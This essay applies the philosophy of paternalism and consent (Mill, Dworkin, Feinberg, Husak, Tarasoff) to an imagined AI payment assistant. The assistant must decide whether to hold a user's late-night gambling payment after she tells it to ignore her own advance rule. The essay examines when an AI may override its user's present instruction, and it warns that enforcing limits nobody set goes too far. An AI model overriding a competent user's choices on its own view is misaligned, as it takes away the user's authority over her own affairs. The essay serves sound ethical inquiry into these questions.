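# Consent and Paternalism: When an AI May Override a Person's Choices

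## What is paternalism, and what kinds of consent are there?

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. Common examples are a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets and a doctor who keeps a grim diagnosis from a patient to spare her distress. States, hospitals, parents and friends all act this way. Much of the modern argument goes back to John Stuart Mill, who held in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason for anyone else to compel them. A surgeon who operates on a willing patient does not override the patient's choice. But people may also consent long before something happens or approve of it only afterwards, and sometimes others act on the guess that they would have agreed.

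Suppose Mara has an AI assistant that makes payments on her instructions. She sets a rule that for the next 90 days it must hold any gambling payment above $200 that she orders between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On day 40, at 1 a.m., she orders a payment of $1,000 to a betting site and tells the assistant to ignore the rule. If the assistant holds the payment, is it treating her paternalistically, or only doing what she asked?

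### Dworkin's three conditions

Gerald Dworkin, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, proposes a definition there with three conditions. One party, X, acts paternalistically towards another, Y, when:

1. what X does, or fails to do, interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. Y has not consented to it;
3. X's only reason is the belief that it will make Y better off, or otherwise serve Y's interests, values or good.

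Dworkin finds the interference condition the trickiest. He imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it in the first child's interest. The father acts for the child's good and without the child's consent, but the child had no legal claim to the money, and Dworkin can find no liberty that the father has taken away. A warning label on a cigarette packet also falls outside the definition, because smokers can still smoke. If Mara's assistant sends a message reminding her of the rule, she is as free as before, but holding the payment would interfere with her liberty because the $1,000, unlike the inheritance, is already hers.

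The consent condition is met whenever Y has not consented, even if Y has not refused either. Suppose a physician tells a woman that her husband, whose car went off a bridge, died instantly, when in fact his death was ghastly. She does not know about the lie, so she has neither agreed nor objected to it, and the condition is met. The legal philosopher Douglas Husak concludes in *Paternalism and Consent* that people who do consent to their treatment are not being treated paternalistically. He describes a father who withholds ice cream from four-year-old Billy until he eats his vegetables. If Billy came to see the point of vegetables and ate them willingly, the father would have threatened paternalism without having to practise it.

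Whether an interference is paternalistic depends on the motive behind it, not on the result. In *Paternalism* (1971), Dworkin cites a Rhode Island court that upheld a helmet law partly because injured riders might need public support. A legislature that passed the law purely to save public money would not be acting paternalistically, even if the helmets protected riders. Most real laws have mixed motives, and Dworkin later wondered whether the word "only" in his third condition is too strong. On Husak's account, Billy's father acts paternalistically even if his plan makes the boy's health worse. Likewise, if the company behind Mara's assistant holds late-night payments to cut its own fraud losses, the hold is not paternalistic, even on a night when it saves her $1,000.

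### Distinctions among kinds of paternalism

Mill's best-known example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. Suppose he speaks only Japanese and nobody nearby can warn him. Soft paternalism is the view that others may hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even in order to die, on this view they must let him. Hard paternalism is the view that they may sometimes stop him anyway, and the term also covers the act of stopping him. Thaddeus Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, distinguishes the two by whether the conduct is substantially voluntary, and regards soft paternalism as morally uncontroversial. Joel Feinberg, the philosopher most closely associated with the distinction, rejected hard paternalism in criminal law. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*,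 he held that the harm people do to themselves by sufficiently voluntary choices is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. The handbook chapter *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) criticises Feinberg's way of drawing the distinction and considers several others.

A soft paternalist can defend the hold if Mara is drunk at 1 a.m. But if she is sober, knows the odds and wants to bet, and we set aside her earlier rule, only a hard paternalist can defend it.

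Paternalism can also be classified by the kind of mistake it corrects. A man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float is mistaken about means, since the jump will defeat his own purpose. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, he has, at worst, a mistaken end. Dworkin calls paternalism "weak" if it corrects only mistakes about means and "strong" if it also corrects mistaken ends. Pope uses the same two words as synonyms for "soft" and "hard", so it is safer to speak of means and ends. This distinction differs from the one between soft and hard paternalism. Someone who values safety above comfort and knows the risks, but still leaves his seat belt undone, is acting voluntarily and against his own aim. A soft paternalist must therefore let him drive without it, while a paternalist about means may make him buckle up.

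Mara could be in either position. She may think the $1,000 will win back what she lost last week, which is a belief about odds. Or she may think an exciting night is worth $1,000, which nobody can refute by citing the odds. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, asks the slightly different question of whether her present judgment is mistaken by a standard within her own outlook or only by somebody else's. Her rule is some evidence of an internal standard, though a person's outlook can change in 40 days.

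All of this concerns self-regarding acts, whose risks fall on the person who does them or on others who have agreed to bear them. Other-regarding acts harm or endanger people who have not agreed. In his 1971 essay, Dworkin points out that Mill's "one very simple principle" is really two, one for each kind of act. The first is that preventing harm to others sometimes justifies compulsion, which almost nobody disputes. The second is that a person's own good never does. Dworkin counts a ban on making cigarettes as paternalism because smokers can avoid the harm by not smoking, whereas people downwind of a factory cannot avoid its pollution. He calls this kind of paternalism "impure" because it restricts people other than those it protects, in this case the manufacturers. Mara's bet is self-regarding if the $1,000 comes from her own savings, but not if it is her flatmates' rent money.

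### Consent as a power

Consent is a normative power, which means that a person who gives it changes what other people are permitted to do. Hallie Liberto, who has written a book on consent, gives the example of entering someone's home. Entering is trespass until the owner says "come in", which releases the visitor from the duty to stay out.

Her consent releases the visitor only from a duty owed to her, not from duties owed to other people. If a woman lets her neighbour burn leaves in her garden, she can no longer complain about the fire, but the family next door can still complain about the smoke drifting over their washing.

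A yes has this effect only if it is valid consent. Angela Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, lists two widely accepted conditions for validity, which are that consent must be informed and uncoerced. She also distinguishes the view that consent is a public act, such as speech or a gesture, from the view that it is a state of mind. The first view is more workable in Mara's case because an AI assistant has little besides her words to go on.

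Valid consent also requires decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a decision. This wording follows section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or the other. A person who can follow a simple explanation counts as able to understand, and one who can retain the information only briefly may still have capacity. Under section 2, capacity concerns a particular matter at a particular time. A person lacks capacity only if they cannot decide because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary. Nobody may infer incapacity merely from behaviour that might prompt unjustified assumptions. Cardiff University's guide to the Act, *Mental capacity*, adds that the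 Act covers decisions about property and money as well as health.

Medical ethics uses a slightly different list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* entry lists choice, understanding, appreciation and reasoning. Appreciation means, at a minimum, believing that the facts apply to oneself. A gambler may recite the house's advantage and still not believe that it applies to him tonight. The entry covers only medical decisions, and it leaves open whether a person with capacity is also deciding autonomously. Mara's capacity matters at two times, the day she made the rule and 1 a.m. on day 40. A large bet late at night does not by itself show that she lacks capacity.

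### Four kinds of consent

Present consent is permission that a person gives moments before an act. Advance consent is permission given earlier, with enough time in between for circumstances to change. Sun takes an example from a video that went viral in 2013. On a canyon-swinging trip, a woman named Jessica told her boyfriend, Clayton, to push her off the cliff if she could not bring herself to jump. Later that day, at the edge, she repeatedly told him not to push her. He pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad that he had. Clayton had her advance consent, her present refusal, and later her approval. Sun argues that he still wronged her.

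Hypothetical consent is permission that a person did not give but would have given under stated conditions, such as being conscious or informed. *Hypothetical Consent* (Enoch, 2017) uses the standard example of an unconscious patient who needs life-saving treatment. The doctors cannot ask her, but she would surely say yes if they could. Dworkin's 1971 essay extends the idea from patients to whole populations. He argues that because people know they are sometimes ignorant or irrational, it would be prudent for them to take out "social insurance policies" that let a government protect them from themselves within carefully defined limits. Philosophers disagree about whether hypothetical consent can justify anything.

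Subsequent consent is approval given after the intervention. Dworkin introduced the idea for parents, who in effect bet that the child will one day see the wisdom of the restriction. Such consent is different from being glad about the result. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009), Eric Chwang imagines that a prankster throws Chwang's bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, unknown to either of them. Chwang can be glad about how things turned out and still demand payment for the ruined bag. In his view, consent depends on not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and a person can take that attitude after the event as well as before it. He leaves open whether the person must also express it. Husak doubts that consent can be retroactive at all. A man whose first wife left him may later be happier with his second, but that doesn't mean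 he consented to the first one's leaving. So neither philosopher would accept Jessica's gladness as proof of consent, and Chwang would want to know whether she gave up her complaint against Clayton.

In Mara's case, the rule is advance consent and the order at 1 a.m. is a present refusal. If the assistant holds the payment, she might give subsequent consent in the morning. If she had never made a rule and the assistant held the payment based on a guess about what she would want with a clear head, it would be relying on hypothetical consent.

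### The puzzle

If the rule still counts as Mara's consent at 1 a.m., the assistant has her permission, so Dworkin's second condition fails and the hold is not paternalism. If her order to ignore the rule cancels that consent, the assistant has no permission, and holding her money needs the same justification as it would for a customer who had never made a rule. Consent does not justify paternalism in either case. *Monstrous Impersonation* (Pope, 2005) raises this kind of objection to consent-based arguments for hard paternalism in general, which it finds "torn between incoherence and lacking moral force". Pope argues that policymakers should drop these arguments and openly weigh the benefit of a restriction against the liberty it takes away.

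The first half of the puzzle is less damaging than it looks, because it is a question of definition. Dworkin doesn't specify in his second condition when consent must be absent. The hold is paternalistic if he means "without consent at the time", but not if he means "without consent at any time". His 1971 definition had no consent condition. It covered interference with liberty for reasons that concern only the good of the person coerced, so under it the hold is paternalistic whatever Mara agreed to earlier. Yet in the same essay, Dworkin distinguishes Odysseus's case from the paternalistic laws he discusses. Odysseus knew that the Sirens' song would enchant him, so he ordered his men to tie him to the mast and refuse his later pleas. Dworkin thinks the crew were entitled to ignore those pleas because Odysseus had actually agreed to this. If Mara's permission still stands, her assistant is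 in the same position as the crew, and it hardly matters whether the hold is called paternalism.

Mara's case therefore depends mainly on whether a present refusal cancels earlier consent. Sun argues that consent to what others do to one's body must always be revocable. But she leaves out property, and notes that a gift is an unproblematic case of irrevocable consent, so her argument doesn't cover Mara's clause, which is about money.

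Husak tries to avoid the question. He imagines two gamblers at a casino door, alike in every relevant way except that Smith once signed a lifetime ban on himself and Jones did not. Husak tentatively argues that the manager should treat them identically, by asking whether keeping them out is reasonable. Smith's signature may be evidence that he has a problem, but it does not otherwise affect whether the manager may keep him out. Applied to Mara, this means the assistant may hold her payment only if it may also hold the payment of a customer with the same habits who never asked it to. That is hard to accept, and Husak himself worries that earlier consent may settle who is entitled to step in. His worry seems especially strong here because, while a parent has some standing to interfere with a child without being asked, it is not clear that a payment assistant has any standing beyond what its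 user gives it.

### The parts of a consent clause

Mara's rule is a consent clause, in which a person agrees in advance to let another party stop their later actions under stated conditions. Casinos and betting firms already offer similar self-exclusion agreements, which let people have themselves barred from gambling for a future period. Long notes in *Theorising Gambling Self-Exclusion Agreements* that several jurisdictions now require operators to offer them. A consent clause has five parts.

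| Part | What it settles | Mara's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that brings the clause into force | She orders a gambling payment above $200 between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. |
| Permitted action | What the other party may do | Hold the payment |
| Duration | How long the clause lasts | 90 days |
| Who decides | Who judges whether the trigger has occurred | Not stated; in practice, the assistant |
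| Way out | How the person can suspend or end the clause early | Not stated |

Her trigger depends on the time and the amount. The assistant would hold a large payment she made sober at 11 p.m., but not one she made drunk at nine, and six payments of $190 would each fall below the limit. However, the assistant does not have to judge her state of mind. Husak contrasts the casino manager with Jill, who is looking after her friend Eric's car keys at a party. Jill can see whether Eric is drunk, while the manager cannot tell whether Smith still has a gambling problem. Mara's assistant is closer to the manager. It does have to judge whether a payment counts as gambling, which may not be obvious when the money goes through an intermediary. The instruction to "hold" a payment also leaves unclear whether the $1,000 goes out at 6 a.m. or waits for a new order.

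How easily Mara can cancel the clause affects how far it interferes with her. Husak thinks that a default people can change easily and without penalty influences their choice but does not interfere with it. If Mara could cancel her clause with one tap, it would be little more than a reminder. By contrast, New Jersey's casino self-exclusion, as Husak describes it, lasts for a minimum of one year, for five years or for life, and the gambler cannot revoke it during the chosen period. Feinberg, whom Husak quotes, held that an earlier choice must govern when a person has voluntarily given up the right to revoke it, or has told someone else not to accept contrary instructions later. Mara did neither, so her assistant has to work out whether "ignore the rule" is an ordinary change of mind or the order she made the rule to stop.

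## Does stopping harm to others require the person's consent?

If Mara reached into a shop's till, nobody would ask whether she had agreed in advance to let someone stop her. The usual explanation is the harm principle from Mill's *On Liberty*, which holds that society may use power over an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others, whether through legal penalties or the pressure of public opinion. Others may argue or plead with a person for that person's own good, but may not compel them.

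Mill did not think that every harm to others justifies interference. Whoever wins a competitive examination disappoints the other candidates, and society rightly does nothing about it unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Mill's harm principle therefore needs an account of which harms justify interference.

Joel Feinberg defined the relevant sense of harm in *Harm to Others*, the first of his four volumes on the limits of the criminal law, and summarised the definition in the third, *Harm to Self* (Feinberg, 1986). A harm in this sense is a setback to someone's interests that also violates their rights. Either can happen without the other. A stranger who crosses your garden while you are on holiday and leaves no trace violates your right but doesn't set back your interests. When a shopkeeper loses customers to a better shop, his interests are set back, but nobody has violated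 his rights.

Consent matters because doing something to a willing person does that person no wrong, a principle lawyers express in the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*. A friend might lend Mara $1,000, knowing that she will bet it and may never repay it. If she loses the bet, the friend is poorer but has no grounds for complaint. On Feinberg's definition, the friend has not been harmed.

In *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, Saunders counts any setback as a harm, so a person who consents to one is still harmed but not wronged. He thinks Mill should have said that society may interfere only to prevent harm that the sufferer has not consented to, whoever causes it. This wording explains why others may hold back the man at the damaged bridge, since he has not agreed to fall. It makes soft paternalism part of the harm principle, whereas Feinberg treats most of it as a separate idea. Saunders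 and Feinberg agree that when an act endangers other people, what matters is whether the people who would be harmed consent.

### Why the wrongdoer has no veto

Consent releases others only from duties they owe to the person who gives it. A thief's consent to being stopped would therefore matter only if bystanders owed him a duty to leave him alone while he stole. Feinberg holds that a person doesn't have the final say over whether to steal from a careless merchant's till, because that decision directly affects someone else's interests. Requiring the thief's agreement would also let him decide whether the merchant gets any protection. The merchant's consent would matter, because it could make the money a gift.

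The thief still has rights, so nobody may break his arm to save a loaf of bread. Four limits apply to stopping someone from harming others, even when what that person is doing is plainly wrong.

Feinberg's harm principle includes a necessity requirement. A restriction must be effective, and there must be no equally effective alternative that does less damage to other values. Proportion requires weighing how serious and how likely the harm is against the liberty at stake, and Feinberg thinks legislators should ignore trivial harms.

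Mill says that an official or "even a private person" may stop someone who is evidently preparing a crime, without waiting for it to happen. But he warns that governments abuse prevention more easily than punishment, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. He thinks a ban on poison, for example, would be right if only murderers bought it. Since other people need it, he would instead let the law make sellers record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. Imminence matters largely because of necessity, since a distant danger leaves time for gentler measures. Mill does allow a person's record to justify earlier action. He would let the law penalise someone previously convicted of drunken violence merely for getting drunk again.

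The last limit is that the intervener needs reliable evidence, and how much they need depends on what they plan to do. A credible report may be enough to justify a quiet warning but not enough to justify locking a door.

### Four hard cases

Many acts mainly harm the person who does them but also burden a family or the public. Mill admits this, and thinks society may intervene when such an act breaks a "distinct and assignable obligation" to someone else. If a man's drinking leaves him unable to pay his debts or support his children, society may punish him for failing his creditors and children, but not for the drinking. Likewise, Mill would punish a police officer for being drunk on duty, but nobody simply for being drunk. If an act breaks no specific duty and hurts no identifiable person, Mill thinks society can bear the inconvenience for the sake of freedom.

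Feinberg tests this line with a bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor every evening and gets up fresh for work. The man could spend his evenings improving his talents or stimulating the economy. His colleagues may be sad for him, and he may set a bad example. Feinberg judges that all these effects together are too indirect to make the drinking anyone else's business. The judgment would be different if the man had a child at home who needed his care in the evenings.

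The second hard case is harm to a consenting adult. In Feinberg's example, B is drunk and badly informed when he agrees to a dangerous proposal from A. Others may stop A, because B's agreement is not real consent. If B agrees again the next morning, sober and fully informed, the harm principle no longer gives anyone a reason to intervene.

Consent to maiming is more troubling. Saunders replies that such consent is often defective, which justifies a delay to check it. He adds that if officials cannot tell whether consent is real, a complete ban may be the only way to protect people who have not truly agreed. Those who have agreed then lose some liberty for the sake of others, so the ban is not paternalistic towards them. *Consent to Harm* (2009) asks whether violations of dignity, unlike physical injuries, are harms that nobody can consent to. If so, others could block a willing person's choice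 in the name of her own dignity, which looks very much like hard paternalism.

Some acts harm others only when many people do them. The exhaust from one car has no measurable effect on anyone's lungs, but the exhaust from a million cars does. Feinberg looks for ways to regulate such acts without banning them outright or allowing them without limit. He reasons similarly about people who withdraw from ordinary life to smoke opium. Ten thousand self-supporting smokers may be nobody else's business, but if half the population joined them, the rest might be unable to keep a community going. He calls the point at which withdrawal becomes a public danger the "garrison threshold", after a besieged settlement that needs every defender.

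Accumulated harm is a poor reason to stop one person, because whether her act adds to a serious harm depends on what thousands of other people do, which an onlooker usually cannot see. A legislature can estimate the total and set a limit, tax or licence requirement for everyone. If Mara's assistant held her bet because gambling losses weaken the economy, it would be enforcing a limit that nobody had set.

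The fourth case is Dworkin's "impure" paternalism, which restricts one group in order to protect another. Feinberg prefers to call it "indirect", since "impure" suggests a diluted form. He gives the example of a usury law that punishes A for lending to B at 50% interest, even though B badly wants the loan. Such a law can resemble one that applies the harm principle by protecting B from A. Feinberg distinguishes them by asking whether B's genuine consent would lift the ban, which it would under the harm principle but not under indirect paternalism. Dworkin's *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the consumer must have access to the relevant information. So a payment company that refuses to deal with betting sites in order to protect its customers is acting paternalistically towards those customers.

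Mill was unsure whether people should be free to run gambling houses. He thought that if people may gamble, others must generally be free to advise them to gamble. But the owner of a gambling house makes a living by encouraging them, and Mill saw considerable force in the argument for protecting people's choices from that kind of pressure. He would not say whether the argument justifies punishing the owner while the gambler goes free.

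### Testing a claim of harm to others

James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge and critic of Mill, thought it was hopeless to distinguish acts that affect only oneself from acts that affect others. In a passage that Saunders quotes, he compares this to separating acts that happen in time from acts that happen in space. Every act has some effect on someone else, so anyone who wants to stop an act can find a third party to protect.

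John Rees replies, as Saunders reports, that only effects on other people's interests should count. Jeremy Waldron limits what counts even further, arguing that, for Mill, nobody has an interest in avoiding the distress of having their convictions challenged. These replies help, but they don't settle disputes about money or safety, where the effect on other people's interests is real but small.

Motorcycle helmet laws are an example of this relabelling. Some American judges assumed that a helmet law needed a link to other people's safety, so they argued that a flying stone might hit a bareheaded rider, who would then lose control and injure someone else. In a 1968 case, Judge A. C. Miller answered that a legislature worried about stones would require windshields. Other defenders of the laws pointed to the cost of ambulances and hospital beds. Feinberg discusses Dworkin's reply that the state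 could make riders buy extra insurance as a condition of their licence.

Anyone who claims that an act would harm others should name the people at risk, identify which of their rights it would violate, and give some reason to think they have not agreed. Two tests then help show whether the claim is a pretext. The first is to replace the foolish act with a sensible one that has the same effect on the others. Mill, for example, says that a man who fails his family would be just as much to blame if he had put their money into the most prudent investment. The second is to replace the proposed restriction with one that protects others equally well but leaves the person freer, such as windshields and insurance. If the intervener would not object to the sensible act, or would not accept the less restrictive measure, the harm to others was probably an excuse.

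One argument for helmet laws remains after both substitutions. A rider's death may traumatise witnesses, his family and the motorist who hit him, and insurance cannot prevent that. Feinberg considers this the strongest non-paternalistic argument for the laws, but he is unsure whether it succeeds. If it does not, he would oppose any criminal penalty for riding without a helmet. But the same argument would count against mountaineering. It also fails the earlier requirement to name a right, unless people have a right that others stay safe to spare them distress. Mill thought a man whose bad habits grieve his family may deserve reproach for unkindness, but he said the same of harmless habits that his family finds painful.

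### Who may step in?

Even when it is right to stop an act, not everyone has standing to stop it. Almost anyone may grab the arm of a man who is about to stab someone. But a stranger in a bar who sees a father spending the rent money on drink may not take the father's wallet, even though the father is wronging his children. Standing depends on the intervener's relationship to the people involved and on how drastic the intervention is. A person who is permitted to intervene may still have no duty to do so.

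The best-known legal case on that duty is *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (Supreme Court of California, 1976), which arose from a killing in Berkeley in 1969. The opinion recounts the events as the victim's parents alleged them. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help have Poddar committed. Officers detained him, decided that he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months after confiding in Moore.

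The court had to decide whether the parents could sue. Under the common law, people generally have no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn those it endangers. An exception applies to anyone with a special relationship to the dangerous person or the victim, and the court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient is enough. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning her, telling the police or taking other steps. The court did not rely on Poddar's agreement in its reasoning. The parents' claim against the police officers failed because they had shown no such relationship between Poddar and the police.

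The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court answered that therapists need only use ordinary professional skill, and that in this case they had predicted the killing. In an earlier case, the court had required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could confine someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. It required less certainty for a warning, which takes away nobody's liberty, and was willing to accept some unnecessary warnings to save lives. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, wanted the duty to apply only when a therapist has actually predicted violence. He also thought the police, whom Moore had told, were probably better able to protect Tatiana than she was to protect herself.

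The professionals' other objection was that patients will not speak openly if their therapists may repeat what they say. Justice Tobriner's majority opinion accepted that confidentiality matters, but held that it must give way as far as necessary to keep others safe. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," he wrote. The ruling went further than the court's first decision in the case. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* reports that the first decision, in 1974, required only a warning, and that the duty still worried clinicians three decades later. Mondaq's *Tarasoff, Obsessive Compulsive Disorder and the Duty to Warn* reports that other US states responded unevenly, and that some, such as New Jersey, made the duty mandatory.

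Those differences between states let researchers test whether the duty saves lives. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared homicide rates across states that adopted different kinds of law at different times. He found that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised the homicide rate by 5%. He suggests this is because some patients forgo treatment that would have prevented violence. Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with such laws, but no effect among adults.

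These results raise a serious concern, but they come from one researcher and rely on state-level death rates, which do not show whether any particular patient avoided therapy. The adult result also fits poorly with the proposed explanation. If the laws keep potentially violent adults out of treatment, one might expect them to keep suicidal adults out too. Mill's view allows for this kind of outcome, because he held that society should not enforce a responsibility to others when the attempt would cause greater evils than it prevents. A warning can therefore be right in Tatiana's case even if a law requiring one in every similar case increases deaths overall. AI companies that refer users to the police also risk deterring people from confiding.

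### The rent money

In a variation on Mara's bet, the $1,000 is her sister's rent money, which her sister has paid into their joint account. The rent is due on Friday, and the account holds little else. At 1 a.m. on Wednesday, Mara orders the assistant to send the $1,000 to the betting site.

Many banks let either holder of a joint account spend the whole balance, but that doesn't determine what Mara owes her sister. The bet might win, but Mill's principle covers a definite risk of damage to another person as well as definite damage, and the sister has not agreed to the risk. The assistant therefore doesn't need Mara's consent to hold the payment. Her 90-day rule is irrelevant, whether or not she has revoked it. The sister's consent would make a difference if she knew what the money was for. If Mara had told her it was for car repairs, she would not have consented to a bet.

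We can use Mill's investment example to test the assistant's reasons. If the assistant is protecting the sister, it must also hold the $1,000 when Mara tries to put it into a savings bond, whether at noon or at 1 a.m. An assistant that blocked the bet but let her spend the same money on a laptop would be acting on its view of gambling.

The assistant needs better evidence than the word "joint" on the account, such as a deposit from the sister labelled "rent" or a regular payment to her landlord. If the account held $2,500, of which $1,500 was Mara's own, the bet would leave the rent untouched and the assistant would have no reason to hold the payment on the sister's behalf. Necessity and proportion favour a short hold on this one payment, with an offer to use Mara's own savings instead, but not freezing the account. The danger is imminent enough because the money may be hard to recover once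 the betting site has it, whereas Mara would miss one night's bet if the payment waited until morning.

The assistant also has better standing than the stranger in the bar. Mara is asking it to move the money, so by declining it only refuses to take part in wronging her sister. It would need much more authority to lock Mara out of the bank's own website if she went there next. Telling the sister requires more authority than declining but less than locking Mara out. *Tarasoff* offers limited support for telling her, since it concerned therapists and a threat to life, but its rule about disclosing only what is essential is useful. The assistant could tell the sister that a pending payment would leave too little for Friday's rent, which she could work out from the account anyway, without mentioning the betting site.

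If Mara moves $1,000 of her own savings into the account before placing the bet, the rent is safe and the sister has nothing to complain about. Mara may still lose just as much money, but the harm principle no longer gives the assistant any reason to stop her.

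## Which choices must be respected, and why?

Once the rent is safe, Mara can hurt only herself by betting. Suppose she is sober, knows the odds and has thought it over. On the mainstream view, as van Oosterum describes it in *Paternalism and Exclusion* (2024), stopping her would be wrong unless something weightier justifies it. Philosophers disagree about why it would be wrong. Her 90-day rule can excuse the assistant only if it removes whatever makes stopping her wrong, so what advance consent has to do depends on which explanation is right.

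### What is wrong with overriding a competent adult?

Mill has two arguments for respecting people's choices. One is that people usually judge their own good best. They know their feelings and circumstances firsthand and care more than anyone else how their lives turn out, so outsiders who interfere will mostly make things worse. The other is that choosing is itself part of a good life. In a passage that Cholbi quotes in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016), Mill lists what a person needs in order to choose his own plan of life, including observation, judgement and the self-control to keep to a decision. Someone who lets the world choose for him, Mill says, needs only an ape's ability to imitate. Mill concludes that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if another way would be better in itself.

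The word "usually" limits the first argument. Dworkin pointed out in a 1971 essay that an argument from good results supports only a presumption against interference, because an outsider may sometimes know better. An assistant with three years of Mara's betting records might predict her regrets more accurately than she can. Mill's other argument still applies, since a plan the assistant chose for her would not be her own. But Mara wrote the 90-day rule herself. On Mill's view, the assistant's case is stronger if she was better able to judge when she wrote the rule, and if the rule helps her keep to a decision she had thought through.

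Feinberg wanted a prohibition that would hold even when the outsider is right. He argued that each person has sovereignty over their own life, meaning the final say whether or not they choose well, and he compared this to a nation's self-government. In a passage Arneson quotes, Feinberg says a person must decide what to do with his life "for better or worse", simply because it is his.

This authority belongs to the person as she is now. Arneson imagines young people who take up smoking for the image, knowing that many older smokers regret having started. If their choice is voluntary enough, their likely regret does not give anyone a right to stop them, just as a borrower's later regret does not cancel a debt. So on Feinberg's view, Mara's gratitude in the morning would not make the hold any less paternalistic. Advance consent is different because a person with authority over her future can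 also make binding commitments about it, so Feinberg lets an earlier choice govern if she gave up the right to revoke it. For Mara's rule to govern, she must have given up that right, and the rule must have been voluntary enough when she made it.

Two other philosophers, Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong, focus more on the paternalist's attitude. As Cholbi reports, Shiffrin thinks paternalists try to take over a decision that belongs to someone else and substitute their own judgement, which is both an intrusion and an insult. Quong thinks paternalists act on a low opinion of another adult's reasoning, willpower or ability to manage emotions, and so treat that adult as less than an equal.

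Quong thinks paternalism need not restrict anyone's liberty. Van Oosterum repeats his example of a friend who asks you for a loan that you are sure he will spend badly, perhaps on drugs. If you refuse for his own good, you take nothing that belongs to him, so the refusal does not easily meet Dworkin's interference condition. Quong would still call it paternalistic. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant can treat a user paternalistically by declining to help, even if the user can easily do the same thing elsewhere.

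It is less clear who insults whom when no individual makes the decision. *Paternalism at a Distance* argues that the complaint about unequal status does not apply to the state, because a state and a citizen are not the kinds of things whose status can be compared. We should be concerned instead with the attitudes of the officials who make and carry out its policies. The same seems true of software, so Mara's complaint would be against the people who decided how the assistant treats gamblers.

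For Shiffrin and Quong, advance consent helps justify an intervention if the judgement behind it is Mara's own. She had already concluded that her willpower fails late at night when she made the rule, so the assistant is acting on her own low opinion of her 1 a.m. self. Her trigger also leaves the assistant little to judge. If she had told it to stop her whenever she was being stupid, it would have to rely on somebody else's idea of stupidity.

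Cholbi builds on both accounts to explain why some kinds of paternalism are worse than others. He distinguishes three rational powers. Recognition is the ability to see an option as worth considering; discrimination is the ability to choose among such options; and satisfaction is the ability to carry out the choice. He imagines a recovered alcoholic who doesn't want her adult son to drink. She could interfere with his recognition by keeping him away from alcohol so that drinking never occurs to him, for example by choosing only restaurants that don't serve it and driving off friends who drink. She could interfere with his discrimination by exaggerating the dangers of drinking. If he has already decided not to drink, she could interfere with his satisfaction by hiding a hard-drinking friend's invitation to a bar.

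Cholbi considers the campaign of concealment the worst of these and the hidden invitation the least bad. A mother who controls what her son can consider also controls what he can choose and do, and shows the deepest mistrust of him. A paternalist should therefore interfere with the least fundamental power that will achieve the aim. In Mara's case, holding a payment is less objectionable than misstating the odds, which is less objectionable than secretly removing betting sites from her search results. But this ranks acts only by how paternalistic they are. Cholbi accepts that tying a woman to a chair to keep her from a dessert may be worse overall than lying to her about the taste, even though tying her up interferes only with satisfaction.

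He thinks that an act is not paternalistic if the person affected gave minimally rational consent to it, because their own will then authorises it. He extends this to psychiatric patients who agree in advance to be treated by force when they are incompetent, but Mara is competent when she changes her mind.

The most recent account is Jonathan Parry's *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)* (2026). Parry, a philosopher at the London School of Economics (LSE), argues that each of us has a right to control how others may use our good, much as we control how they may use our bodies and property. Using someone's good here means justifying an action by saying that it benefits them. In a 2024 talk of the same title, he concluded that when people reject a benefit, others may not appeal to it as a justification. If Mara refuses the benefit, the assistant's makers cannot defend the hold by pointing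 out that she still has her $1,000, just as a neighbour who took her car after she said no could not defend himself by saying that he needed it. LSE's 2026 summary of the paper also covers people who try to benefit us without adequately consulting our will. That would include the physician who lied to the widow about her husband's death, although she never refused the kindness.

On this account, Mara's rule has to give others permission to act for her good, and that permission must still be in force at 1 a.m. Parry's comparison leaves open whether it is. Sun thinks consent concerning a person's body must always be revocable, so if a person's good is like her body, Mara's order to ignore the rule ends the permission. If it is more like property, the permission may survive.

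| Account | What is wrong with overriding a competent adult | What advance consent must do to remove the wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | Outsiders usually judge her good worse than she does, and a life they choose for her is not her own | Express her own better-placed judgement, as part of a plan she chose |
| Feinberg | She has the final say over her own life, however badly she uses it | Be voluntary enough when she gives it, and give up the later freedom it restricts |
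| Shiffrin | The intervener replaces her judgement with their own | Supply the judgement, precisely enough that the intervener only has to apply it |
| Quong | The intervener treats her as less able to run her life, and so as less than an equal | Make the low opinion of her later abilities her own |
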